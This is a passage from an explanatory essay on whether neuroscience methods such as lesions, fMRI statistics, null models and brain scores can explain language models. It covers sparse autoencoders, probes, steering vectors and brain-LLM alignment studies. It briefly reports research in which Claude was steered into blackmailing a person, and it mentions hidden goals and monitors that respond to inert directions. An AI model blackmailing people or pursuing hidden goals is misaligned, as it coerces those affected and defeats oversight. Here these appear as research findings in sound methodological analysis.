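where neither W nor H may contain negative numbers. W records how much each transistor contributes to each of six patterns, and H records how strong each pattern is at each moment. Together they contain only about 620,000 numbers. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

Both findings are true, but the clock synchronizes the chip's parts whatever program is running, so it explains little about how the chip runs a game. Jonas and Kording also had help that a neuroscientist would lack. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

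They had perfect recordings of everything, yet their explanation fell well short of the engineer's. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), partly inspired by their experiment, defines reverse engineering as a summary that is both faithful and economical. A description in terms of registers and adders meets both requirements. The full simulation is faithful but far too long for anyone to grasp, and the six patterns are short but leave out the computation.

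### Objections from neuroscientists

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience told him they had once had the same idea, and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The article also quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the chip to exact specifications, whereas brains evolved and keep rewiring themselves as they learn. A chip can also run any program, while in a brain "the software is the hardware". And a brain has many circuits that can take over when others fail.

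*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog post, expands on this last point. Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate so that a game designer need not think about transistors, and there is little reason to expect a single transistor to track anything in the game. Brains change through many small adjustments that depend on how the whole animal fares, which may tie individual neurons more closely to the outside world. That would explain why neuroscientists have found cells that respond to Jennifer Aniston, while researchers using the same methods found nothing comparable in the chip.

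These differences are real, but several should have made the chip easier to study. It behaves identically every time and has only one type of transistor, while a brain has hundreds of types of neuron. A brain's redundancy also makes lesions harder to interpret.

A better objection is that starting up a video game uses much of the chip at once, so a failure could have almost any cause. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, or if they had controlled which instruction it was carrying out. They also say that knowing a processor contains adders would have let them search for one. They were testing what they call the "naïve use" of each method, and an investigator who followed up each result with a new experiment might have done much better.

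The neuroscientist Michael Lewicki made a related point to Communications of the ACM. Astronomers had catalogued the movements of the planets long before Kepler found laws describing them and Newton explained those laws with gravity. More observations alone would not have produced the theory.

### Which objections apply to language models

A language model resembles a brain more than a chip in one important respect, because training stores knowledge in its weights. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its architecture to the processor that runs it. In the chip experiment, researchers damaged the processor, while the program was in the game cartridge. In a language model, they damage or alter the program itself. A network may well have a component devoted to the Golden Gate Bridge,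 whereas the processor could not have had a transistor devoted to Donkey Kong.

Training also makes networks redundant, so the warning about lesions applies to them at least as strongly. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) showed in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* how misleading single lesions can be, even in a network of 19 neurons. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce the network, which played Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person.

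Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections did almost no harm. But cutting only the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more harm than any other single lesion. Cutting a second connection, which carried a signal from one of the inputs to neuron 0, then restored the network's play. Neuron 0 stood for doing nothing, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Without that inhibition, the input drove neuron 0 so hard that the network froze. Cutting the input connection removed the signal that the inhibition had counteracted, so the network could play again.

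To account for such combinations, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It averages the difference a part makes across all possible orders of adding the parts. If we consider only the brake and the input, we can score normal play as 1 and frozen play as 0. With neither connection, the network plays normally. Adding the brake first changes nothing, and adding it after the input raises the score from 0 to 1, so its value is (0 + 1)/2, or ½. Adding the input first lowers the score from 1 to 0, and adding it after the brake changes nothing, so its value is (−1 + 0)/2, or −½. A researcher who cut only the input would have seen no change and missed the harm it can do.

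Even 19 neurons allow 2¹⁹, or 524,288, combinations of lesions, so Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the Shapley values from random samples. Nobody could test every combination in a language model. The Shapley values showed only which parts mattered. To learn why, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to trace the signals between those parts, which they could do because the network was so small.

Tuning curves can mislead in trained networks as well. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* examined a network that had learned to predict a chaotic series of numbers. The neuron with the weakest connection to the output varied greatly in its activity but little in its contribution to the result.

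The complaint about poor experiments applies less to language models, because researchers can choose every word a model processes. This is close to the control Jonas and Kording wished they had. But researchers have no list of known signals to check their findings against, and they can't be sure that a model contains anything like an adder.

### Whether full access brings understanding

Chris Olah of Anthropic thinks researchers have a much better chance of understanding language models than brains. In his note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, he points out that researchers can record every neuron in a model and also know the strength of every connection, whereas a brain's wiring map mainly shows which connections exist.

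He made the case to neuroscientists in a 2026 keynote at the Cosyne conference in Lisbon. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, an attendee's account, he asked for their help in understanding what AI companies are building and said there were two to three years left to make a difference. He argued that anyone who can't understand a language model probably can't understand a brain either. The audience responded coolly and applauded an openly hostile question. The attendee agreed with the argument but thought he had misjudged his audience, because most of the researchers who mainly wanted to study intelligent systems had already left for AI.

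The chip experiment supports only part of Olah's case. Jonas and Kording had nearly all the access he describes, and it was not enough to understand the chip. But they made little use of the freedom this access gave them to design new experiments, and that freedom may matter more than the recordings.

A year earlier, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had argued against the whole programme in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They were answering an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour through its individual neurons and the circuits they form. Hendrycks and Hiscott think this is the wrong level at which to study a complex system, and note that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule of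 air.

Their main argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind has to leave out some of a model's behaviour. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built something far simpler. The omissions will tend to be the unusual cases, where the dangers often lie.

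Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the poor record of interpretability research and conclude that its returns have been "roughly nonexistent". In one study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear theme, but the theme disappeared when researchers tried a different set of sentences. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had been worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

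The compression argument is a strong reason to doubt that a whole model can be explained briefly. But people understand the 6502 without holding its 3,510 transistors in mind, because they can think about an adder separately from the rest of the chip. Engineers designed the chip to allow this, and nobody knows how far training creates parts that can be understood separately. An explanation of one behaviour may also be useful even if the rest of the model remains obscure.

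Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, by reading and changing patterns spread across many neurons. This needs the same access to a model's activations as Olah's work, so they disagree with him less about access than about how to use it. The emotion vectors in Claude and the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o are patterns of this kind, and changing them changed how the models behaved. Those results make it hard to defend "roughly nonexistent" as a verdict on interpretability in general, but they also suggest that Hendrycks and Hiscott's focus on these larger patterns was sensible.

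Seol blames a lack of theory instead, and argues that interpretability researchers are repeating the chip study's mistake by "draping correlation maps" over networks without knowing what structure to expect. This is too harsh, because some of the methods he criticises change a network's activations, which goes beyond correlation. His point about theory is better supported, since Jonas and Kording said better theories could have helped them.

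The blog post *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* gives the most careful answer. Researchers can find internal variables that track the world, and can sometimes change them to alter behaviour. They cannot yet explain a model's behaviour as precisely as people can explain how turning a key starts an engine, and the post's author expects the same answer for brains. In the meantime, Jonas and Kording suggest that neuroscientists test their methods on systems with known answers, which would also suit interpretability research. Researchers could build a network that follows a known procedure and see whether colleagues who have not been told the procedure can find it.

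## A dead salmon, untrained networks and false findings

Jonas and Kording tested the methods of brain science on a chip they already understood. Another way to test a method is to use it on a null model, such as a dead salmon, the best-known example in neuroscience. A null model lacks whatever the method is meant to detect, so any finding must be false.

### The salmon in the scanner

*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* describes an fMRI study of a salmon that "was not alive at the time of scanning". Bennett, Baird and colleagues first presented the study as a conference poster in 2009. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, the salmon came from a fish market and went into the scanner an hour later. The team showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling.

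They then compared each voxel's signal while a photograph was on the screen with its signal during rest. Several voxels in the brain cavity and a few in the spinal column passed a threshold of p < 0.001, meaning that noise alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand tests.

The salmon's scan appeared to show brain activity because the analysis ran so many tests. A typical fMRI scan has about 130,000 voxels, so a threshold of one in a thousand would let through about 130 by chance. The team also required at least three neighbouring voxels to pass together, but this is a weak safeguard because signals in neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together even when they are only noise.

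Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Suppose a researcher runs 600 tests on pure noise and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. About 30 tests (600 × 0.05) will come out positive. If the tests are independent, at least one false positive is virtually certain (the probability is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰⁰).

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. The whole study would then produce 0.05 false positives on average, and the chance of one or more is at most 5 per cent.

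A threshold this strict will also miss real effects. It is stricter than fMRI requires, because neighbouring voxels share much of their signal, so 600 voxels amount to fewer than 600 separate tests. A less strict method limits the false discovery rate, the share of reported findings that are false. If 100 voxels pass at a rate of 5 per cent, about five of them should be false. Bennett and colleagues tried this method and a stricter one designed for brain scans. No voxel in the salmon passed either test, even when they relaxed the limit from 5 per cent to 25.

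Every major fMRI program already included such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. Bennett and colleagues found a correction in 74 per cent of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage*, and in only 9 of 42 presentations at one conference session. *Go Figure* complains that people now cite the salmon as proof that fMRI itself is unreliable. The original paper may have encouraged this, because its one picture showed the "active" voxels before correction, and only the text reported that none were left afterwards.

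### What fMRI researchers learned afterwards

Some of the corrections turned out to be faulty too. In 2016 Anders Eklund and colleagues analysed scans of resting people as though the people had been doing a task, so any effect they found was false. Common methods for testing clusters of voxels should have produced a false positive in 5 per cent of analyses, but they did so in up to 70 per cent. The methods relied on wrong assumptions about how the signals of neighbouring voxels are related.

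Correction also doesn't help if researchers, for example, pick the voxels that correlate best with a personality score and then report the correlation in those same voxels. The figure will be too high because they have favoured voxels where noise happened to strengthen the correlation. Scientific American's *Lessons from a dead fish* reports an analysis that found that almost half the neuroimaging studies in well-known journals had biases that could distort their conclusions.

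Even careful researchers can disagree about the same scans. In a 2020 study by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one dataset. No two teams analysed it in exactly the same way, and they reached conflicting conclusions about several hypotheses. Many of their underlying brain maps were similar, so part of the disagreement probably came from later choices, such as where to set a threshold.

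These studies told neuroscientists which analyses to distrust, but even a real activation leaves them with the problem of reverse inference.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI researchers have similar problems. As their equivalent of the dead salmon, they used BERT, an early Google language model, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied correlated with whether the review was favourable. A simple probe could also tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones better than chance, including sentences it had not seen in training.

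The comparison with the salmon is imperfect, because the photographs left no trace in the fish, while the words of a review do affect a random network. Even if BERT's token vectors are random, "dreadful" gets the same one every time. The average over a sentence therefore still carries information about its words, and a probe can learn which words tend to appear in bad reviews. The probe's success shows that sentiment can be read from the activations, but not that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

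Sparse autoencoders, the networks that OpenAI's team used to find the "toxic persona" feature, raise the same difficulty. Each one tries to rebuild a list of activations x from a long menu of directions d₁, d₂, …:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each z is the strength of one feature. Training adjusts the directions and strengths to make the following total small:

|x − x̂|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first part measures how far the rebuilt activations x̂ are from the originals. The second grows as the autoencoder uses more features, so training pushes most of the z's to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. In the earlier toy case of three features sharing two neurons, an ideal autoencoder would recover the three directions.

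In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models of several sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described each feature, and the team tested how well the description predicted which words would activate the feature. In the larger models, features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones. But when the team gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The structure therefore came from the text, as it probably did with BERT. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network may perform a simple computation of its own, which the autoencoder captures correctly.

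The scores also did not reflect a difference between trained and random networks. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract. In random networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens, regardless of layer.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One version, whose directions were kept close to their random starting points, scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. It did about as well as the ordinary one (0.73 against 0.72) at editing single facts, such as changing a model's output to place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language.

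The directions could still learn a good deal while staying "close" to where they started. Each could turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that began at right angles to a real feature could reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 means identical. When the team froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data containing 3,200 known features, and the results are more worrying. Autoencoders of four designs accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the more realistic version of the data, but three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The researchers blame the usual measures of success and do not reject autoencoders altogether.

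Experiments that change a network's activations can produce false findings too. Suppose we think a network works out 1 + 2 + 4 by adding the first two numbers and then the third. To test this, we could run it on 3 + 5 + 4 and copy the activations that seem to hold the first sum, 8, into the original run. If we are right, the network should now output 12 instead of 7.

Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this test can become uninformative. If researchers may use any rule, however complicated, to match activations to an algorithm's steps, then under fairly weak assumptions they can match any network to any algorithm perfectly. With such rules, over 80 per cent of swaps in random networks had the predicted result. Allowing only simple rules would avoid the problem but miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

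### Several explanations for one behaviour

Comparing a trained network with random ones will not help if several explanations of the trained network fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues think this is the deeper problem and distinguish two forms of it.

In the first, called underspecification, the observations fit more than one explanation. For example, a network that computes the XOR function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It might do this by computing "either input, but not both". It might instead compute "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both procedures give the same answer for all four possible inputs, so we cannot tell from the network's answers alone which one it uses.

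In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to examine every part. They found 85 smaller circuits that each computed XOR perfectly, and on average about 536 ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. They also tested two candidate procedures by swapping activations between runs. Both passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching them to the network.

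Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks, at least up to four, reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models do very many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than these toy networks, but they are far too large for anyone to count their interpretations.

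The second problem is overdetermination, in which several mechanisms could each produce the behaviour alone. Suppose an input is either 0 or 1, two neurons A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees no change and concludes that A is the mechanism. Another switches off A and concludes that it is B. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two explanations are equally simple.

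A different experiment does help. If we set X to 0 but force A to 1, the output becomes 1, although it would have stayed at 0 if only B mattered. Forcing B to 1 also rules out the explanation that only A matters, so both neurons must belong in the account. Choosing this experiment was easy because we knew how the system worked. In a large network, where one part may stand in for another only in certain situations, researchers would first have to discover which experiment to run.

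### How much of a probe result survives

Méloux and colleagues propose to treat an explanation as an estimate that could be wrong. Researchers would state in advance which questions about the network it should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. An explanation e then has the score

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

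where D is the size of the error. If the only question about the last example is what the network normally outputs, then "A alone", "B alone" and "both" all score 0. Once we add questions about forcing A or B to be 1, only "both" does. When several explanations remain tied, researchers should report all of them, just as a drug trial reports a range for the size of an effect.

They should also test their explanation against explicit alternatives. The simplest alternative is that a random network would give the same result. To test it, researchers apply their method to B random copies of the network and count the number k that do at least as well as the trained one. Then

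p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 7 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. A Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons across all 12 layers of BERT would require p to be no more than 0.05/12, which is impossible with fewer than 239 random networks.

Méloux and colleagues used 100 random networks to check three typical probe results. The model in the last row is Pythia-160m, a small open language model.

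| What the probe reads | Against a simple guess | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Every layer much better | No layer reliably better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Better | Only the middle layers better, and by less |
| Location of places (Pythia-160m) | Much better | Final layers better |

For the locations, they kept the trained vectors for the place names and randomised only the layers above them. The vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. The figure was 38 per cent after the random layers and slightly higher after the trained ones. Most of the "map" was therefore present before the network processed the names.

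A result that fails this test may still be true. BERT's advantage over random networks on sentiment grew in the later layers, and a test with more than the 1,000 sentences used here might confirm it. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes directly from the tokens.

The null model has to suit the question. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve equations from physics, found that randomly shuffling the values of a physical quantity was too easy a test, because every smoothly varying quantity passed. It instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) screened 141 hypotheses about networks trained on biological data. At least 15 apparently large effects disappeared under strict comparisons, including one that had been positive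 in all 24 of its original tests.

### Whether there has to be one true explanation

Some researchers would not mind if a network had several explanations. Méloux and colleagues take a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the network, rather than hoping to find the one true algorithm inside it. But they add that once researchers have fixed their questions, some answers are objectively better than others. In the XOR paper, they note that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions.

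The physics comparison is only partly reassuring. Two explanations of an AI system may predict the same behavior in every situation researchers have tested but different behavior in a new one, for example if only one of them includes a hidden goal.

Researchers could also ignore the inside of the network and measure only what it does. Méloux and colleagues accept that how well a model performs on a benchmark's tasks is a clear question with a single answer. But that answer may not hold for other tasks.

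### Why steering is better evidence, and its limits

Steering is the best answer to the salmon comparison because it tests whether a pattern affects what the network does. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude into blackmailing Kyle, which nobody could have done with an untrained network because it produces only gibberish.

Steering can show that a pattern matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. If researchers suddenly silence one brain region involved in song, the bird sings worse at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, its singing recovers. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other circuits that receive signals from the region. Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly what a part is supposed to do, then predicting which other activity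 should change and which should not.

Many different vectors can also have the same effect. Suppose a model's output depends on the first of two neurons and not on the second. Steering with (1, 0) then has exactly the same effect as steering with (1, 5). Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this for small changes. When they steered two models for traits such as politeness and formality, adding random directions at right angles to the original vectors usually made little difference.

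The part of the vector that affects the output may still be meaningful. The problem matters more if researchers use the same vector to monitor a model, because a monitor that multiplied the two activations by 1 and 5 would respond mainly to the second neuron, which has no effect on the output.

A failure to steer also does not show that a concept is absent. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined five kinds of factual knowledge in the middle layer of a small Google model. A probe could read all five from the activations, but steering there had no effect.

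Steering needs its own null models. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two: a random direction that resembles the model's usual activations, and a direction produced by repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels. For Claude's emotion vectors, the second would mean assigning the stories to emotions at random and computing a new "desperate" vector.

Such a check would be useful because adding and subtracting almost any influential direction should have opposite effects, at least when the changes are small. The opposite effects on blackmail are therefore weaker evidence than they may seem. It is more telling that the desperation vector made blackmail more common and the calm vector made it rarer, as their names suggest. If a vector from shuffled stories changed Claude's behaviour just as much, we would have little reason to call the original vector "desperation".

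## Language models compared with human brains

Untrained networks can mislead researchers who study brains as well as those who study language models. In 2021 researchers reported that language models could predict activity in the human brain, and that untrained networks, whose weights are random, also did surprisingly well. They took the untrained networks' success as a hint that the design of these networks resembles the brain's. Later work traced that success to the length and position of the sentences people had read.

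### Predicting a brain recording from a model

To compare a model with a brain, researchers give both the same sentences. They record a person's brain activity and the model's activations at one layer, then fit a linear regression, which predicts the response of each voxel or electrode as a weighted sum of the activations:

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are the activations and ŷ is the predicted response. The researchers fit the weights on most of the sentences, then use them to predict the responses to the sentences they held back. They need this test because a layer often has more activations than there are sentences. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 1,600 activations at each layer, so a regression could fit the responses to a few hundred sentences perfectly without finding any pattern that holds for other sentences.

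The result is a correlation r between the predicted and recorded responses. Since a person's recorded response to a sentence varies from one reading to the next, no predictor could reach a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation the noise would allow, called the noise ceiling c, and report

brain score = r / c

A model can have a high brain score and still explain little of the variation in the recordings. Suppose r is 0.32 and the ceiling is 0.40, which gives a brain score of 0.80. The share of variation that a prediction explains is roughly the square of the correlation, so the model explains about 10 per cent, and the best possible predictor would explain only 16 per cent.

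### The claim of near-perfect prediction

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. Two were fMRI recordings, one of people reading short passages and the other of people listening to stories. The third came from electrodes on the surface of patients' brains as they read separate sentences word by word. The team used recordings from the language network, a set of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to both spoken and written language.

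GPT-2 XL predicted the responses to the passages and the separate sentences at close to 100 per cent of the ceiling, but the responses to the stories at only 32 per cent. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44, while performance on other language tasks showed no such relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is "optimized for predictive processing".

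The ceilings were 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the separate sentences and 0.20 for the stories. A model with a perfect score would therefore have explained about 10, 3 and 4 per cent of the variation. The ceilings were low because of noise in the recordings rather than the models, but "nearly 100 per cent" still referred to a small part of what the instruments recorded.

### Sentence length, position and a leak in the data

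Two overlapping teams reanalyzed the same recordings and found simpler explanations for much of the score (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*; Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*).

The first problem was that the 2021 study assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as several training sentences. Brain recordings made close together in time tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the words. A regression can therefore do well by predicting that the brain will respond to a sentence much as it did to neighbouring sentences.

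Feghhi and colleagues tested how much this mattered by building a predictor with no information about the words. It treated sentences from the same passage as similar, especially if they were close together, and sentences from different passages as unrelated. With random splits, this predictor roughly matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three sets of recordings. For the stories, they found that it explained over 100 times as much variation as GPT-2 XL did.

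When the team held back whole passages instead, the wordless predictor necessarily scored zero, and GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero. The link between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain activity mostly disappeared, remaining only when the comparison included simple models that give each word the same vector in every context. Those simple models predicted brain activity less well than full language models, as Schrimpf and colleagues had reported.

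The team then asked how much of GPT-2 XL's remaining success came from simple properties of the text. They measured this with

share accounted for = 1 − (R²both − R²simple) / R²model

where R² is the fraction of variation that a predictor explains in the held-back data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model alone explains 4 per cent, the simple properties explain 3.6 per cent, and the two together explain 4.2 per cent. The model adds only 0.6 points to the simple properties, so they account for 1 − 0.6/4, or 85 per cent, of its success.

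In the real data, Hadidi and colleagues tested sentence position, word count and, for the passages, fixed word vectors. These accounted for more than 85 per cent of GPT-2 XL's success on the passages, more than 80 per cent on the separate sentences and nearly all of it on the stories.

Position and word count alone accounted for essentially everything that an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict about brain responses. Feghhi and colleagues explain that a random network carries information about word count because its neurons have positive outputs on average, so summing the activations over a sentence gives larger totals for longer sentences. The network also adds a particular vector at each position in the text, which makes sentences at the same position look alike. The untrained network was a good null model here, but the 2021 study had treated its score as a discovery about the brain.

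These criticisms have limits. Activity at many of the electrodes builds up over a sentence as the person works out its meaning, so position in the sentence may partly stand in for meaning. Small, noisy datasets also put large models at a disadvantage against simple predictors. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found only one with random splits. Studies with longer stories and more data often find that models that are better at predicting the next word are also better at predicting brain activity.

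According to *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to find sentences that would raise or lower activity in the language network, and the sentences had the intended effect when people read them. This evidence doesn't depend on explaining old recordings. The model could hardly have done this without capturing something relevant about the brain, although the experiment controlled only what people read, not how their brains processed it.

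### How the match changes as models learn

If language models were becoming more like people in general, we might expect their match to the brain to keep improving as they got better. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues tested this with models of eight sizes, at 34 points during training on 300 billion tokens, using five sets of brain recordings. For at least one set, they predicted responses to an entire story that the regression had not seen, which prevents information from leaking between neighbouring sentences.

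The models' match with the brain's language network followed their formal competence (knowledge of a language's rules) more closely than their functional competence, which includes using language to reason about the world. *Language models resemble more than just language cortex*, a forum summary, reports that further training made the models more capable without bringing them closer to the language network. The commentator Stephen Downes describes the match as gradually fading and speculates that language may be what limits human thought.

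That speculation goes well beyond the evidence, and so would the conclusion that the models were becoming alien. The human language network does not do most of a person's reasoning. There is therefore little reason to expect a model that has already learned grammar to look more like the brain areas that handle grammar as it learns arithmetic or geography.

A study of the two halves of the brain supports the same conclusion. Early maps of how well language models predict brain activity were puzzlingly similar on the left and right, although strokes on the left side are much more likely to damage language. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* found that a difference in prediction between the two sides emerges as a model acquires formal competence. Sentence length and position would not obviously produce that pattern.

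*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models made to match brain responses poorly. These models lost linguistic ability, and the paper concludes that the match is necessary for that ability. A weaker conclusion seems safer. Brain responses to sentences depend on the words and their grammar, so a model that can no longer predict the responses has probably lost some information about words and grammar, which it would need whether or not it worked like a brain.

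### Which features predict the brain

A brain score shows that something in a model's activations predicts brain responses, but it doesn't identify which features are responsible. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, replaced the raw activations of a small Google model with features from a sparse autoencoder. The brain data came from eight people who had listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each, in an unusually powerful scanner.

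The team also gave the regression the average surprisal of each sentence, a measure of how unexpected its words are. For a word to which a language model gives probability p,

surprisal = −log₂ p

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People read surprising words more slowly, so researchers use surprisal as a rough measure of how hard a sentence is to process.

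Surprisal alone did well in the frontal part of the language network, and in one frontal region the features added nothing significant. In the temporal part the features helped considerably, which suggests that these areas respond more to what a sentence is about. The same contrast appeared in two other sets of recordings. Some of the useful features were easy to name, such as those for scenery, emotions and questions. Others responded to sentences that the tokeniser had cut into fewer pieces. Since the sentences all had the same number of words, these features were probably tracking how common the words were.

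The autoencoder arranges its roughly 32,000 features from general to specific. The first 128, or 0.4 per cent, accounted for most of the accuracy in predicting the language network's activity. Lepori and colleagues see this as a deeper correspondence than a high score alone would show, because the brain and the model seem to share their main lines of organisation rather than an obscure detail. They rightly caution that the brain may also have features as specific as the model's, which averaging within a voxel blurs together.

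One group of voxels outside the main pattern responded to sentences about people and their relationships. In five of the eight listeners, 143 of the 178 voxels that best fitted this description lay in an area near the back of the left temporal lobe that other studies have linked to thinking about other minds. The team had not specified this area in advance. But they had not separately mapped that function in these listeners either, so attributing it to these voxels because of their location would be a reverse inference.

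Social content is also where models have fallen short. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the brain responses to stories that GPT-2 XL failed to predict mainly involved social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Further training on these subjects narrowed the gap, as training did in the visual puzzles, so at least part of the gap came from what this old model had not learned.

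### Switching off a model's language units

Prediction cannot show that a part of a model is necessary for language, so researchers have also tried lesions. Neuroscientists find a person's language network by comparing their brain activity when they read sentences and when they read strings of made-up words, such as "blick dorfed the sprell". In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the same comparison on 18 language models. They ranked each model's units by how well their activity distinguished sentences from made-up words, then switched off the top-ranked units.

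Removing a selected 1 per cent of the models' units disrupted their ability to predict the next word and lowered their scores on other language tests. Removing the same number of other units at random did less harm. The selected units also responded to different kinds of text similarly to the human language network, and they predicted its activity better than randomly chosen units did.

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), like *The LLM Language Network*, found a large gap between chosen and random units. It identified neurons in Llama-3, Meta's openly available model, that seemed important for recognising parts of speech. The table shows how often switching off these neurons, or random ones, changed the part of speech.

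| Part of speech | Changed after removing key neurons (%) | Changed after removing random neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2 | 4.1 |
| Verb | 46.3 | 4.5 |
| Adverb | 37 | 0.85 |
| Noun | 22.3 | 4.9 |

These are large effects, but random units are a fairly easy baseline to beat. Silencing a unit that is very active while the model reads sentences will probably disrupt the model more than silencing a random one, whatever the unit does. The contrast with nonwords also has a weakness in models. A tokeniser breaks a nonword like "sprell" into odd fragments, so some "language" units may respond to familiar tokens rather than to grammar or meaning. Naming a unit after the ability that is lost without it would repeat the mistake of labelling a transistor the "Donkey Kong transistor" because the game fails when it is removed.

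AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same approach to look for units that matched the brain's networks for solving demanding problems and for thinking about other people's beliefs. Removing these units impaired mathematics or social reasoning in some models but not in others. Either the models differ in how they organise these abilities, or the contrast doesn't reliably find the units these abilities depend on.

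### Comparing the damage with a stroke

In a news report from EPFL, the Swiss university where AlKhamissi works, the team compares the damaged models with people whose stroke has severely impaired their language but spared everything else. AlKhamissi asked whether a damaged model that handles images could still identify objects or do mathematics. Such strokes are informative because so many other abilities survive them, so the comparison depends on whether the models' other abilities survive too.

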